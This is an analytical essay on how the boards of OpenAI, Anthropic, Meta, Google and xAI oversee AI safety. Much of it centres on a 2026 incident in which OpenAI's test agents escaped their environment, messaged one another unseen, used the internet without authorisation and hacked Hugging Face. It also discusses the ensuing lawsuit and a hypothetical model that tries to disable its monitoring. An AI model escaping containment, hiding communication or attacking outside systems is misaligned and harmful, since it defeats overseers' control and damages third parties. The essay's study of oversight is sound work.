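OpenAI says its outside directors are independent, and before the 2026 appointments *Our structure* described every director except Altman that way. Under the California agreement, an independent director must not be an employee or manager and must have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. The second part is a weak test because Group's board decides whether a director passes it. A customer's chief executive may be capable of voting against a supplier, but the directors who decide that are the chief executive's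 colleagues.

The Foundation has money at stake too. Its share of Group was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, and it will receive more shares if Group's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this bonus could push the SSC to move faster. The mission-only rule forbids the committee to consider the bonus, but members may find it hard to ignore such a large sum.

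### Two formal delays

In November 2025 Kolter refused to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. When he had to answer under oath six months later, he said that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had delayed the model. He also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

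This is evidence that the SSC does more than approve what managers give it. The informal delays may be the more encouraging part, since a committee that keeps asking for data is at least reading what it receives. In terms of the five conditions, the directors had a concern and acted on it, and the company waited.

The testimony is much less informative about what would happen in a serious conflict. Kolter said the committee "requested" the delays, and managers' ready acceptance of a request doesn't show that they would obey an order they hated. OpenAI may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because both delays were short and cost little. Waiting two weeks for another round of tests is a much smaller demand than cancelling a model worth billions, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close the two delays came to either.

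### Who stopped work in September 2026?

OpenAI made a much more expensive decision in September 2026, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the SSC ordered either step, it used far more power than Kolter described in court.

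The accounts of the decision don't establish who ordered the pause. In a later essay credited to Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, the company said it had used the time for safety and security work and that pausing had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises the essay without identifying who made the decision. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* attributes both the pause and the cancelled model to "the company", which could mean Altman and his managers, Group's board or the SSC.

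That evidence doesn't show whether the SSC played a part in these decisions. If managers stopped on their own, the episode resembles Anthropic's delay of Mythos. If the SSC made them stop, then its authority extends to training as well as releases, and the company obeyed when it had a lot to lose by doing so. That would be the best evidence so far that a small board can satisfy the fifth condition, and OpenAI could provide it by publishing a few dates and minutes.

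### Why Paul Christiano joined

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. When he joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026, he was a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. He sits on the SSC and is a non-voting observer on Group's board.

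The OpenAI Foundation stated that Christiano, in his role as a government adviser, will recuse himself from all model evaluations and from everything related to OpenAI. The recusal does not restrict his work on the committee. It prevents him from evaluating a company he helps govern, or its rivals, but it also deprives the government of his help with the work he knows best.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) was unusually blunt for a new director about his reasons for joining. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described these figures as rough statements of belief rather than the output of a model. A constant risk of 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years, so he apparently expects the danger to grow.

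OpenAI has predicted that it could have systems capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months, while Christiano thinks this could take anywhere from several months to several years. He believes these systems could then help build better ones, and that within six months the field could make more progress in algorithms than it has in nearly a decade, which would result in superintelligence. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and he thinks this could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. If anyone builds superintelligence before solving that problem, he expects humans to lose control of it permanently, and most people could die.

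The step from automated research to superintelligence within months is the most disputable. Christiano concedes that the evidence is very uncertain, since a shortage of computing power or diminishing returns could slow progress. But his case for a stronger SSC doesn't depend on the transition being that fast. Even a 1% chance of the same outcome would justify a committee with the time and staff to look for it.

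Christiano does not think OpenAI, or the industry, is on course to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion" by improving its safeguards, sharing evidence and slowing down where necessary. He wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's practices, and that he was encouraged by how seriously the other SSC members took these issues. The *OpenAI Report Card* suggested that the appointment was a public relations move, since it came soon after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may well have wanted good publicity, but it still put someone on the committee who understands the technical arguments and has publicly said that most people could die, which makes it harder for the other members to overlook a warning.

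### The unpublished record

Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The SSC would be difficult to judge that way because OpenAI has published neither the September 2024 document that defines the committee's authority nor the contract that gives it an approval right. Kolter has cited confidentiality as his reason for not discussing particular cases. This has some merit, since a full account of why a model is dangerous could help people misuse it, but confidentiality is a poor reason to withhold the committee's rules or the number of people who work for it.

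The 2025 agreements require Group to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. OpenAI had published no report by early September 2026, before the first year ended in late October, and it is unclear whether one has appeared since. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the first report to explain when the SSC had delayed models, what resources it had, and how managers informed it of safety incidents. It also asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive a sale of shares to the public, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner. The reporting requirement does not mention the SSC, so OpenAI is not obliged to include any of this.

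## The 2026 Hugging Face incident and what overseers knew

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) running on OpenAI's models left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had first seen warning signs more than six weeks earlier. The attack was far from a catastrophe, and OpenAI says it did not touch customers' data, but the company called it a "warning shot". Many of the dates are public, so the incident is a fair test of the second condition, that warnings reach the directors in time.

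### From the first messages to the public report

Most of the dates below come from two documents OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. Someone may have told the directors even where the last column is marked "None known". Not For Private Gain reviewed the public record in September and could not establish whether the SSC had heard about the earlier failures.

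| Date (2026) | What happened | Public evidence that the SSC or either board knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training start leaving one another messages. Around 26 May an internal team notices this, and also sees agents using the internet when they should not. | None known |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. | None known |
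| 4–6 July | Agents' activity knocks out an internal system. Responders find an administrator-level compromise, take the system offline and rebuild it. | None known |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. | None known |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face. | None known |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a breach. OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected. | None known |
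| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests. | None known |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare findings, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible. | None known |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. | Yes: OpenAI says it is briefing the SSC regularly on new controls |
| 24–28 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved. | Yes: OpenAI says the SSC is overseeing its review |
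| 18–26 August | OpenAI announces new safeguards and slower training, then publishes its technical report. | In general terms: OpenAI says its safety governance processes covered the investigation |

OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to work out its own part in the attack. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, but at first nothing connected the activity to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found material from Hugging Face among files the agents had stored and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that its own investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems. By then it was a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

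### Where the warnings stopped

At least two groups of employees had seen agents exchanging messages before the attack: the team that noticed it in late May and the responders who traced the alert of 27 June. Yet OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the failure of 5 July did not realise the agents had a shared message board, or what their communication meant. The security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and testing restarted. The warning had not passed from one part of the company to another, and this failure occurred well below the level of the board of directors.

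The June decision is easier to defend than it looks in hindsight. The test required agents to find and exploit software flaws, so suspicious activity may have looked like the test working as intended. The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because responders had just found a serious compromise of one of OpenAI's own systems. On 6 July OpenAI reported the software flaw behind the compromise to the outside firm that makes the system, so that firm knew about part of the problem before the tests resumed. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether any of its directors also knew by then.

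OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident. In the shorter post, it says some of those signs "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report, published the same day, it says only that they "could have". OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

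The company has since promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This rule might have changed the decision on 27 June if staff had classed that alert as severe.

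None of the four changes OpenAI lists for its response process specifies when staff must tell the SSC. During the July response, teams reported regularly to executive leadership, so the directors may have depended on executives to pass information on, which failed in 2023. Kolter has the right to see the safety information that Group's directors receive, but this doesn't help if managers have told neither board.

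Outside researchers could not account for the missing weeks. OpenAI commissioned an analysis from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis may explain the agents' behaviour well, but that period starts on the day testing resumed. It leaves out the team that noticed something in May, the advice on 27 June and the handling of the July breakdown, which matter most for judging how warnings are passed on.

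A later dispute may make staff less willing to raise warnings. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had helped investigate the attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claim that the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The evidence on either side isn't public. The former employees said the dismissals had already had a chilling effect on their colleagues, which could happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them.

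### A power over releases when there is no release

The model that did most of the damage was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The SSC's power over releases therefore gave it no natural occasion to step in on any of the dates above. In an interview carried in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter gave an example of the committee's authority: it could ask for a release to be delayed until the company had dealt with particular risks.

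A review before release comes late in a model's development. The agents first exchanged messages during training, and they attacked Hugging Face during a test. Companies also use new models for their own research before selling them. A model capable of escaping human control could do so at any of these stages, and the company might never reach the point of releasing it.

A model on sale can also be much safer than the same model in the laboratory. OpenAI removes some safeguards during cybersecurity tests to measure a model's full capabilities. The second model in the attack was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that ran without some of the protections customers get. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during this kind of test, and found that ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions could cut the tendency more than a hundredfold. Directors who see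 only the figure for the released product could therefore badly underestimate the risk inside the company.

OpenAI's written rules have a similar gap. The Preparedness Framework applies to models used internally. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version and notes that it largely covers models deployed outside the company. Breaking this second framework, rather than the first, exposes OpenAI to penalties under the California law. The rules backed by those penalties therefore provide the least coverage for the kind of activity that led to the attack.

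The SSC may already have the power it needs. Its approval right seems to cover safety decisions like restarting a hacking test two days after taking a compromised system offline, though the contract needed to settle that is unpublished. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to clarify the SSC's involvement in the decisions that led to the attack.

Part-time directors could not approve every test, nor should they. Testing resumed on 7 July and the attack began four days later, so even a committee that met every two weeks might have met too late. The committee would do better to set rules in advance. It could require staff to tell its chair within hours when agents break out of their limits, and to get the committee's consent before restarting tests after a serious compromise. These rules would slow research. California's attorney general says such events are common, and if so, a committee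 without its own staff would struggle to identify the few that matter.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The defendants in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and up to 100 parties whom the state may name later. The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it developed and tested its models. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing created a public nuisance, which in California law means a harm that affects a community or a large number of people.

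Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report differs slightly. It gives more weight to the company's own alert of 19 July, but also says that information from Hugging Face helped establish the connection.

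California alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta described the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI itself reported these incidents and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. The state says it can't tell how serious they were because OpenAI has refused to provide details.

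The state also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. If staff knew about it at the time, they had another warning to report to their superiors. If they found out only later, OpenAI failed the first condition and perhaps the second.

In the opening pages of its complaint, the state blames an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The state sued both the business and the Foundation, the nonprofit whose committee is supposed to oversee safety. But the complaint refers to the two together as "OpenAI", and its opening allegations don't separate the directors' conduct from the managers'. A board has some responsibility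 for a company's culture because it chooses the chief executive, but a bad culture is weak evidence that particular directors saw a particular warning.

California wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that these include orders to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties against the Foundation and Group would total only $400,000. The court may count differently, but the orders would probably matter much more to OpenAI than the penalties.

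Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The state disputes this and alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties.

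All the state's claims are untested. Bonta repeated them in a newsletter on 22 November, and Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* mentions no court action since the filing. If the case goes ahead, the state could request the SSC's documents and question its members under oath. Most of what the public knows about how the committee uses its powers came from Musk v. Altman, so another trial could reveal more than anything OpenAI has published voluntarily.

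### Similar incidents at other developers

Pusateri has a point that OpenAI isn't alone. Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April. If so, at least one breach went undisclosed for about three months.

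Not For Private Gain says the models at Anthropic and Meta got out after someone accidentally left them in poorly isolated environments. It considers OpenAI's incident the most serious in scope, sophistication and impact. The group has campaigned against OpenAI, but the comparison is plausible given the number of agents and the systems they reached. Pusateri's remark about every major laboratory presumably includes Google, though the statement reporters quoted did not describe a Google incident.

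The boards' role in these cases is even less clear than at OpenAI. Neither Axios nor Not For Private Gain reports when directors at Anthropic or Meta heard about the breaches, or whether they ordered any change. The incidents show that testing at more than one company can harm outsiders, but we can't tell from them whether Anthropic's trust-elected directors, for example, get earlier warnings than OpenAI's SSC. The problem probably extends beyond one company's engineers. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes testimony to Congress in which METR said many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

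### What the directors knew

The documented involvement of OpenAI's directors begins after the attack. In a post dated 21 July, which it later updated, OpenAI (2026) said it was "regularly briefing" the SSC on stricter infrastructure controls and their impact. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that a spokesperson said three days later that the committee was overseeing the review. On 28 July the company added that it would discuss the completed review with the SSC and with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders that advises management. These statements all come from OpenAI. They show that the committee received information and had a formal role in the response, but not what it asked or whether it changed anything.

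It is reasonable to infer that the directors knew nothing before 20 July, because the leaders handling the July breakdown did not understand the agents' communication themselves and could hardly have explained it to a board. But someone on the team that noticed the problem in May could have told Kolter directly, or managers could have mentioned the June alert in a routine briefing. If so, the SSC heard a warning and either failed to grasp it or let testing continue, which would be a failure of the third or fourth condition. Better reporting rules would help if the directors were not told, but would do very little if they were.

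Crediting the directors with the shutdown would also be a guess. OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests on 19 July, within about six hours of the alert and before they knew about the connection to Hugging Face. The company later stopped all work on the main model. The published accounts attribute those decisions to "OpenAI" or its responders. The SSC may have pressed for the wider shutdown or only heard about it afterwards. Kolter could clear up much of this by giving the date he first learned that OpenAI's agents had been getting out.

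## Who can replace the directors at Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

A board's decision to halt a model is more likely to hold if the people it angers can't replace the directors. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has enough votes to replace the whole board. At Anthropic, trustees with no financial stake choose most of the board, so its directors are much better protected. But one of the seats the trustees fill has been empty since May 2026, and Anthropic's founders gained a good deal of power when the company sold shares to the public that November.

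### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and trading began on 19 November. The company now has five classes of share. The table draws on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus and on Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

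| Class | Who holds it | What the holders vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General shareholder matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own, called Founder LLC | The same matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
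| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

Anthropic filed seven drafts of its prospectus. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) found no founders' share in the first, which left control with the trust. A later draft added the share, with no time limit. Based on holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, roughly 13% of the company, and can vote those shares separately. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but doing so would not reduce the 50.1%.

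Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that Anthropic's seven founders each have one vote on how to use the founders' share, and any four can decide. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela therefore need the support of two other founders. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that some decisions need more than a simple majority. If the founders can't agree, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders.

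The arrangement can also end if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. A 450-day period then begins, after which the company takes the share back without paying for it. The trust would keep its own share, which has no expiry date, and public shareholders would elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, so a hostile buyer would need longer to replace it.

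### The trustees and their directors

The LTBT has five trustee seats, one of which was vacant in late October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so nobody outside the trust has a regular say in choosing them.

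According to the prospectus, the trustees should bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees cover the last three well, but none has made a career in AI safety research. To choose good directors, they need to recognise someone who can read test logs, even if they can't read the logs themselves. It would be sensible to give the empty fifth seat to someone who knows AI safety research.

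Before the listing, the trust elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, as loops worked out from public announcements and the company's charter. Common shareholders elected the two Amodeis, and holders of preferred shares, a class for earlier investors, elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust's fourth seat became vacant when Jay Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) confirms that the trust still elects four of the seven directors, but mentions no new director in its account of the listing.

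The vacancy matters more at Anthropic than it would at most companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to fill most of the board's seats, but with one of them empty, its directors hold only three of the six votes, which is short of a majority.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs the board and sits on the committee that nominates directors. Hastings is the lead independent director. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of the board, and this exemption allows Amodei to serve on the committee. The trust still makes the final decision on the four directors it elects, so the exemption probably matters more for the other three seats.

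Both members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, come from the trust's side of the board. Neither is an AI researcher, although Narasimhan must know a good deal from the drug business about stopping a promising product after a bad trial. KSL's report names the two members but doesn't mention any power to halt a release on their own, as OpenAI's safety committee can. If Anthropic's committee can only advise, its members would have to persuade other directors to halt a release.

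### Stopping a release

Suppose Narasimhan and Liddell learn that a model due for release next week has tried to disable its own monitoring. Dario Amodei has seen the same results and thinks the model is safe enough to sell.

The trust can't stop the release, because it neither runs the company nor sets its strategy. The full board has to vote. If it split three to three, Amodei's casting vote under the October charter would let the release go ahead. The two committee members and Hastings would therefore need a fourth vote from Razavi or one of the Amodeis. Razavi may well agree, but her seat is outside the trust's majority, and since the listing the founders have had the most votes in elections for such seats. A fourth trust-elected director would let the trust's directors halt the model on their own. Filling that one seat would strengthen Anthropic's check more than most of the elaborate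 reforms proposed for AI companies, and the trustees could do it without asking the founders.

Once four directors had voted for a halt, the founders could not use their 50.1% of the vote to reverse it, because the board decides whether to release a model and the founders' shares only give them a vote on matters that go to shareholders. The founders could replace Razavi, but if all the trust-elected seats were filled, those directors would still outnumber the other three. Public shareholders could sell their shares. The halt could be reversed if the directors changed their minds or the trustees replaced them with more permissive ones.

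Financial pressure would probably threaten a decision to hold back a model more than any vote would. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and must pay $69.8 billion of that within 12 months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and expected about $79.4 billion more from the share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Those two sums are about three times the next year's commitments, so the company could probably afford to hold back one model for several months. But it could hardly meet the rest of its commitments without much larger sales, so a halt of several years would be much harder to afford.

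Anthropic's shares rose more than 34% on their first day of trading. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the start, but most of the staff's shares are still locked up. If the board announced an indefinite halt, those shares would lose value before employees could sell them. Amazon and Google each have a stake worth more than $100 billion and almost no votes, but they might still be able to press the board to reverse a halt. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023, and it helped to reverse the board's decision to fire Sam Altman.

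Anthropic's directors have one advantage over OpenAI's safety committee, whose clearest published power is over releases. As a company board, they have general authority over the business, so they can also stop a training run or the internal use of a model, provided they learn of the problem. The charter entitles the trust to advance notice of certain events, and loops gives two examples, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Such notice could help the trustees stop a sale of the company's best model to someone dangerous, but it wouldn't help with a model that escaped from a test.

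### Removing the chief executive

The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It can only elect and remove its own directors, so the board would decide. The vote would work nearly the same way as for a release. The charter doesn't let a chief executive break a tie when he has a conflict of interest, as he plainly would here. But a tied motion to remove him would normally fail, so his opponents would still need four votes.

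If the trust's directors refused to replace the chief executive, the trustees could remove them, appoint people who agreed with the trustees and have the new directors vote, though this would take longer. How many trustees must agree depends on the trust agreement. In October, loops complained that this agreement was still unpublished, as was a voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust can appoint. He thought the company might release both as part of the share sale.

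If Amodei were removed as chief executive, he would not have to leave the board. Directors can't ordinarily expel one another, and the founders' share carries most of the votes for his seat, so he could stay and argue with his successor at board meetings. He might lose his say over the founders' share, since Financial Express describes one vote for each "continuing" founder, but the remaining six would presumably be his friends. They could not put him back in charge by a shareholder vote, but they could threaten to resign and take much of the staff with them, which was how Altman got his job back at OpenAI.

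During OpenAI's crisis in 2023, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He said it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. That was good news for anyone afraid of a sudden dismissal, but less reassuring for anyone who wants directors to be able to remove a reckless chief executive. At the time, the trust could not yet elect a majority of the board. Now it can, and with all its seats filled, four directors could remove Anthropic's chief executive, as four directors did at OpenAI.

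### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

If the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz believes, the protection described above is weaker than it looks.

Even if the founders and staff all voted together, they could not replace the trust's four directors in an ordinary board election, so the claim can't mean that. The cover of the prospectus limits the founders' 50.1% of the vote to general shareholder matters, including the election of directors "other than the Class T directors".

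Anthropic's other stockholders may be able to change the trust's rights. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, as a failsafe for an experimental structure. In the charter that loops examined, other shareholders had no way to override the trust, and even converting its shares into ordinary ones required its consent. He reasoned that the failsafe must therefore be in the trust agreement. According to Libnanews, the final prospectus also sets separate conditions for amending the trust's share.

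The employees' new Class E shares carry votes on only a few matters, and protecting or amending the trust could well be one of them. The founders' 50.1% is not a supermajority, so they would need other votes to reach one. This makes Mowshowitz's reading plausible, and he went through the filing in detail. But the cover doesn't list what employees vote on, so it neither confirms nor rules out his claim.

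If the claim is correct, the trust is safe from investors, and from the founders acting alone, but not from a company united against it. This is a realistic danger, since OpenAI's staff united behind Altman within days in 2023. The trustees would have some time, because a formal vote to change the trust should take longer than a meeting to replace a few directors. The employees might also side with the trustees if the dispute were about a dangerous test result they had seen themselves. The need for their consent would then protect the trust from the founders, which may be why Anthropic gave them votes.

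### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied the training of more powerful models to safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that the policy's wording "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models outpaced the safeguards. The essay compares this to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. One longtime critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

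In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge, so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This left the company free to keep developing AI in a close race, when the temptation to neglect safety is strongest. A decent argument for the change is that if a careful developer pauses while level with a careless one, it may only let the careless one get ahead. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause.

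The original policy required the board to consult the trust before approving any changes. If Anthropic followed that rule in February, the directors agreed to drop the pledge and the trustees had a chance to object first. They may have thought the new policy more honest, since a company that would not really pause should say so, or they may have had doubts and given way. Either way, a pledge that the board can amend does not bind the company for long.

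On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei made a new promise that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. He said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure," and he made no exception for a close race. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone and that most of its plan for pacing AI depended on the whole industry. He also noted the company's claim that it will lose to rivals if it can't use its own AI to improve its AI. Even if Amodei is sincere, the directors would have trouble holding him to the promise because the prospectus appears to qualify it.

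As far as is publicly visible, the trust and the board have mostly appointed people. The trustees have chosen directors and new trustees, and the board has set up its safety committee. Neither body is known to have overruled Amodei. The trust and the founders seem to have agreed about delaying Mythos.

### Alphabet, Meta and xAI

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control its parent company, Alphabet. Their special shares carry ten votes each and gave them a little over half of all the votes in 2025. Both men sit on the board, but neither is chief executive. Alphabet's outside directors could therefore overrule the chief executive and make the decision hold, provided that the founders did not object. Brin has worked on Google's AI models, so he would know more about AI than most directors but might also be reluctant to stop work on the models.

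Outside directors at Meta have less freedom to act. Zuckerberg chairs the board, runs the company and had about three-fifths of the votes in 2025. A majority of the directors could lawfully vote to halt a model over his objection, but he could then replace them, because in a Delaware company the holder of most of the votes can usually remove directors without giving a reason. He could also replace the members of a safety committee. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content such as posts, is not part of this structure. According to The Legal 500, a reorganisation of Meta's shares to preserve his control was challenged in Delaware's Court of Chancery in late October 2026.

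xAI, which makes the Grok models, is now part of SpaceX, where Elon Musk is chief executive. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts that sale, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's plan to spread it among seven people. Directors who wanted to halt a Grok model would have to overrule the man with the most influence over their own seats. They also have rockets and satellites to oversee, so a worrying result from an AI test would compete for time with a good many other things that can explode.

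Shareholders at these companies sometimes propose that the board oversee AI more closely. A large vote in favor can embarrass the company, but it can't force a change. At Meta, a proposal that Zuckerberg opposes can win only about 40% of the vote, even if every other shareholder supports it. The equivalent maximum is just under half at Alphabet and below 49.9% at Anthropic, because Anthropic's founders also hold ordinary shares.

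The structure of the board matters more at Anthropic than at Meta or SpaceX. All three have powerful founders, but Anthropic is the only one where people other than the founders choose a majority of the directors.

### Founders or investors?

The case for founder control is that investor control would be worse. A founder who can't be outvoted can delay a product, refuse a contract or spend money on safety research without facing a shareholder revolt over lost profits. Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. The structure also makes it harder to force a merger or campaign to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. That has some value for safety, since a buyer could buy the company for its models and close the teams that test them.

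Investors still bought Anthropic's shares, paying $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range the company had set a week earlier. They may have admired its willingness to put safety first, or doubted that this would ever cost them much. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with several classes of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. That is a good reason to buy the shares, but it isn't evidence that founders handle dangerous products well.

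Meta is a bad precedent for founder control. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Shareholder activists had tried for years to raise the subject at its annual meetings, but the company pushed back, and they lacked the votes to make Zuckerberg respond. Their warnings suggest that investors, some of whom worry about lawsuits and a few about children, do not always favor speed.

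Meta could make up for its mistake afterwards, but a founder who misjudged a model capable of killing millions of people could not. Anthropic's seven founders are probably more worried about that outcome than most executives. But they left the same employer together, some have known one another for more than ten years, and they have staked their careers on the view that building the technology carefully is better than leaving it to others. They are therefore badly placed to notice if that view is wrong, and four of them are enough to cast the deciding share of the votes.

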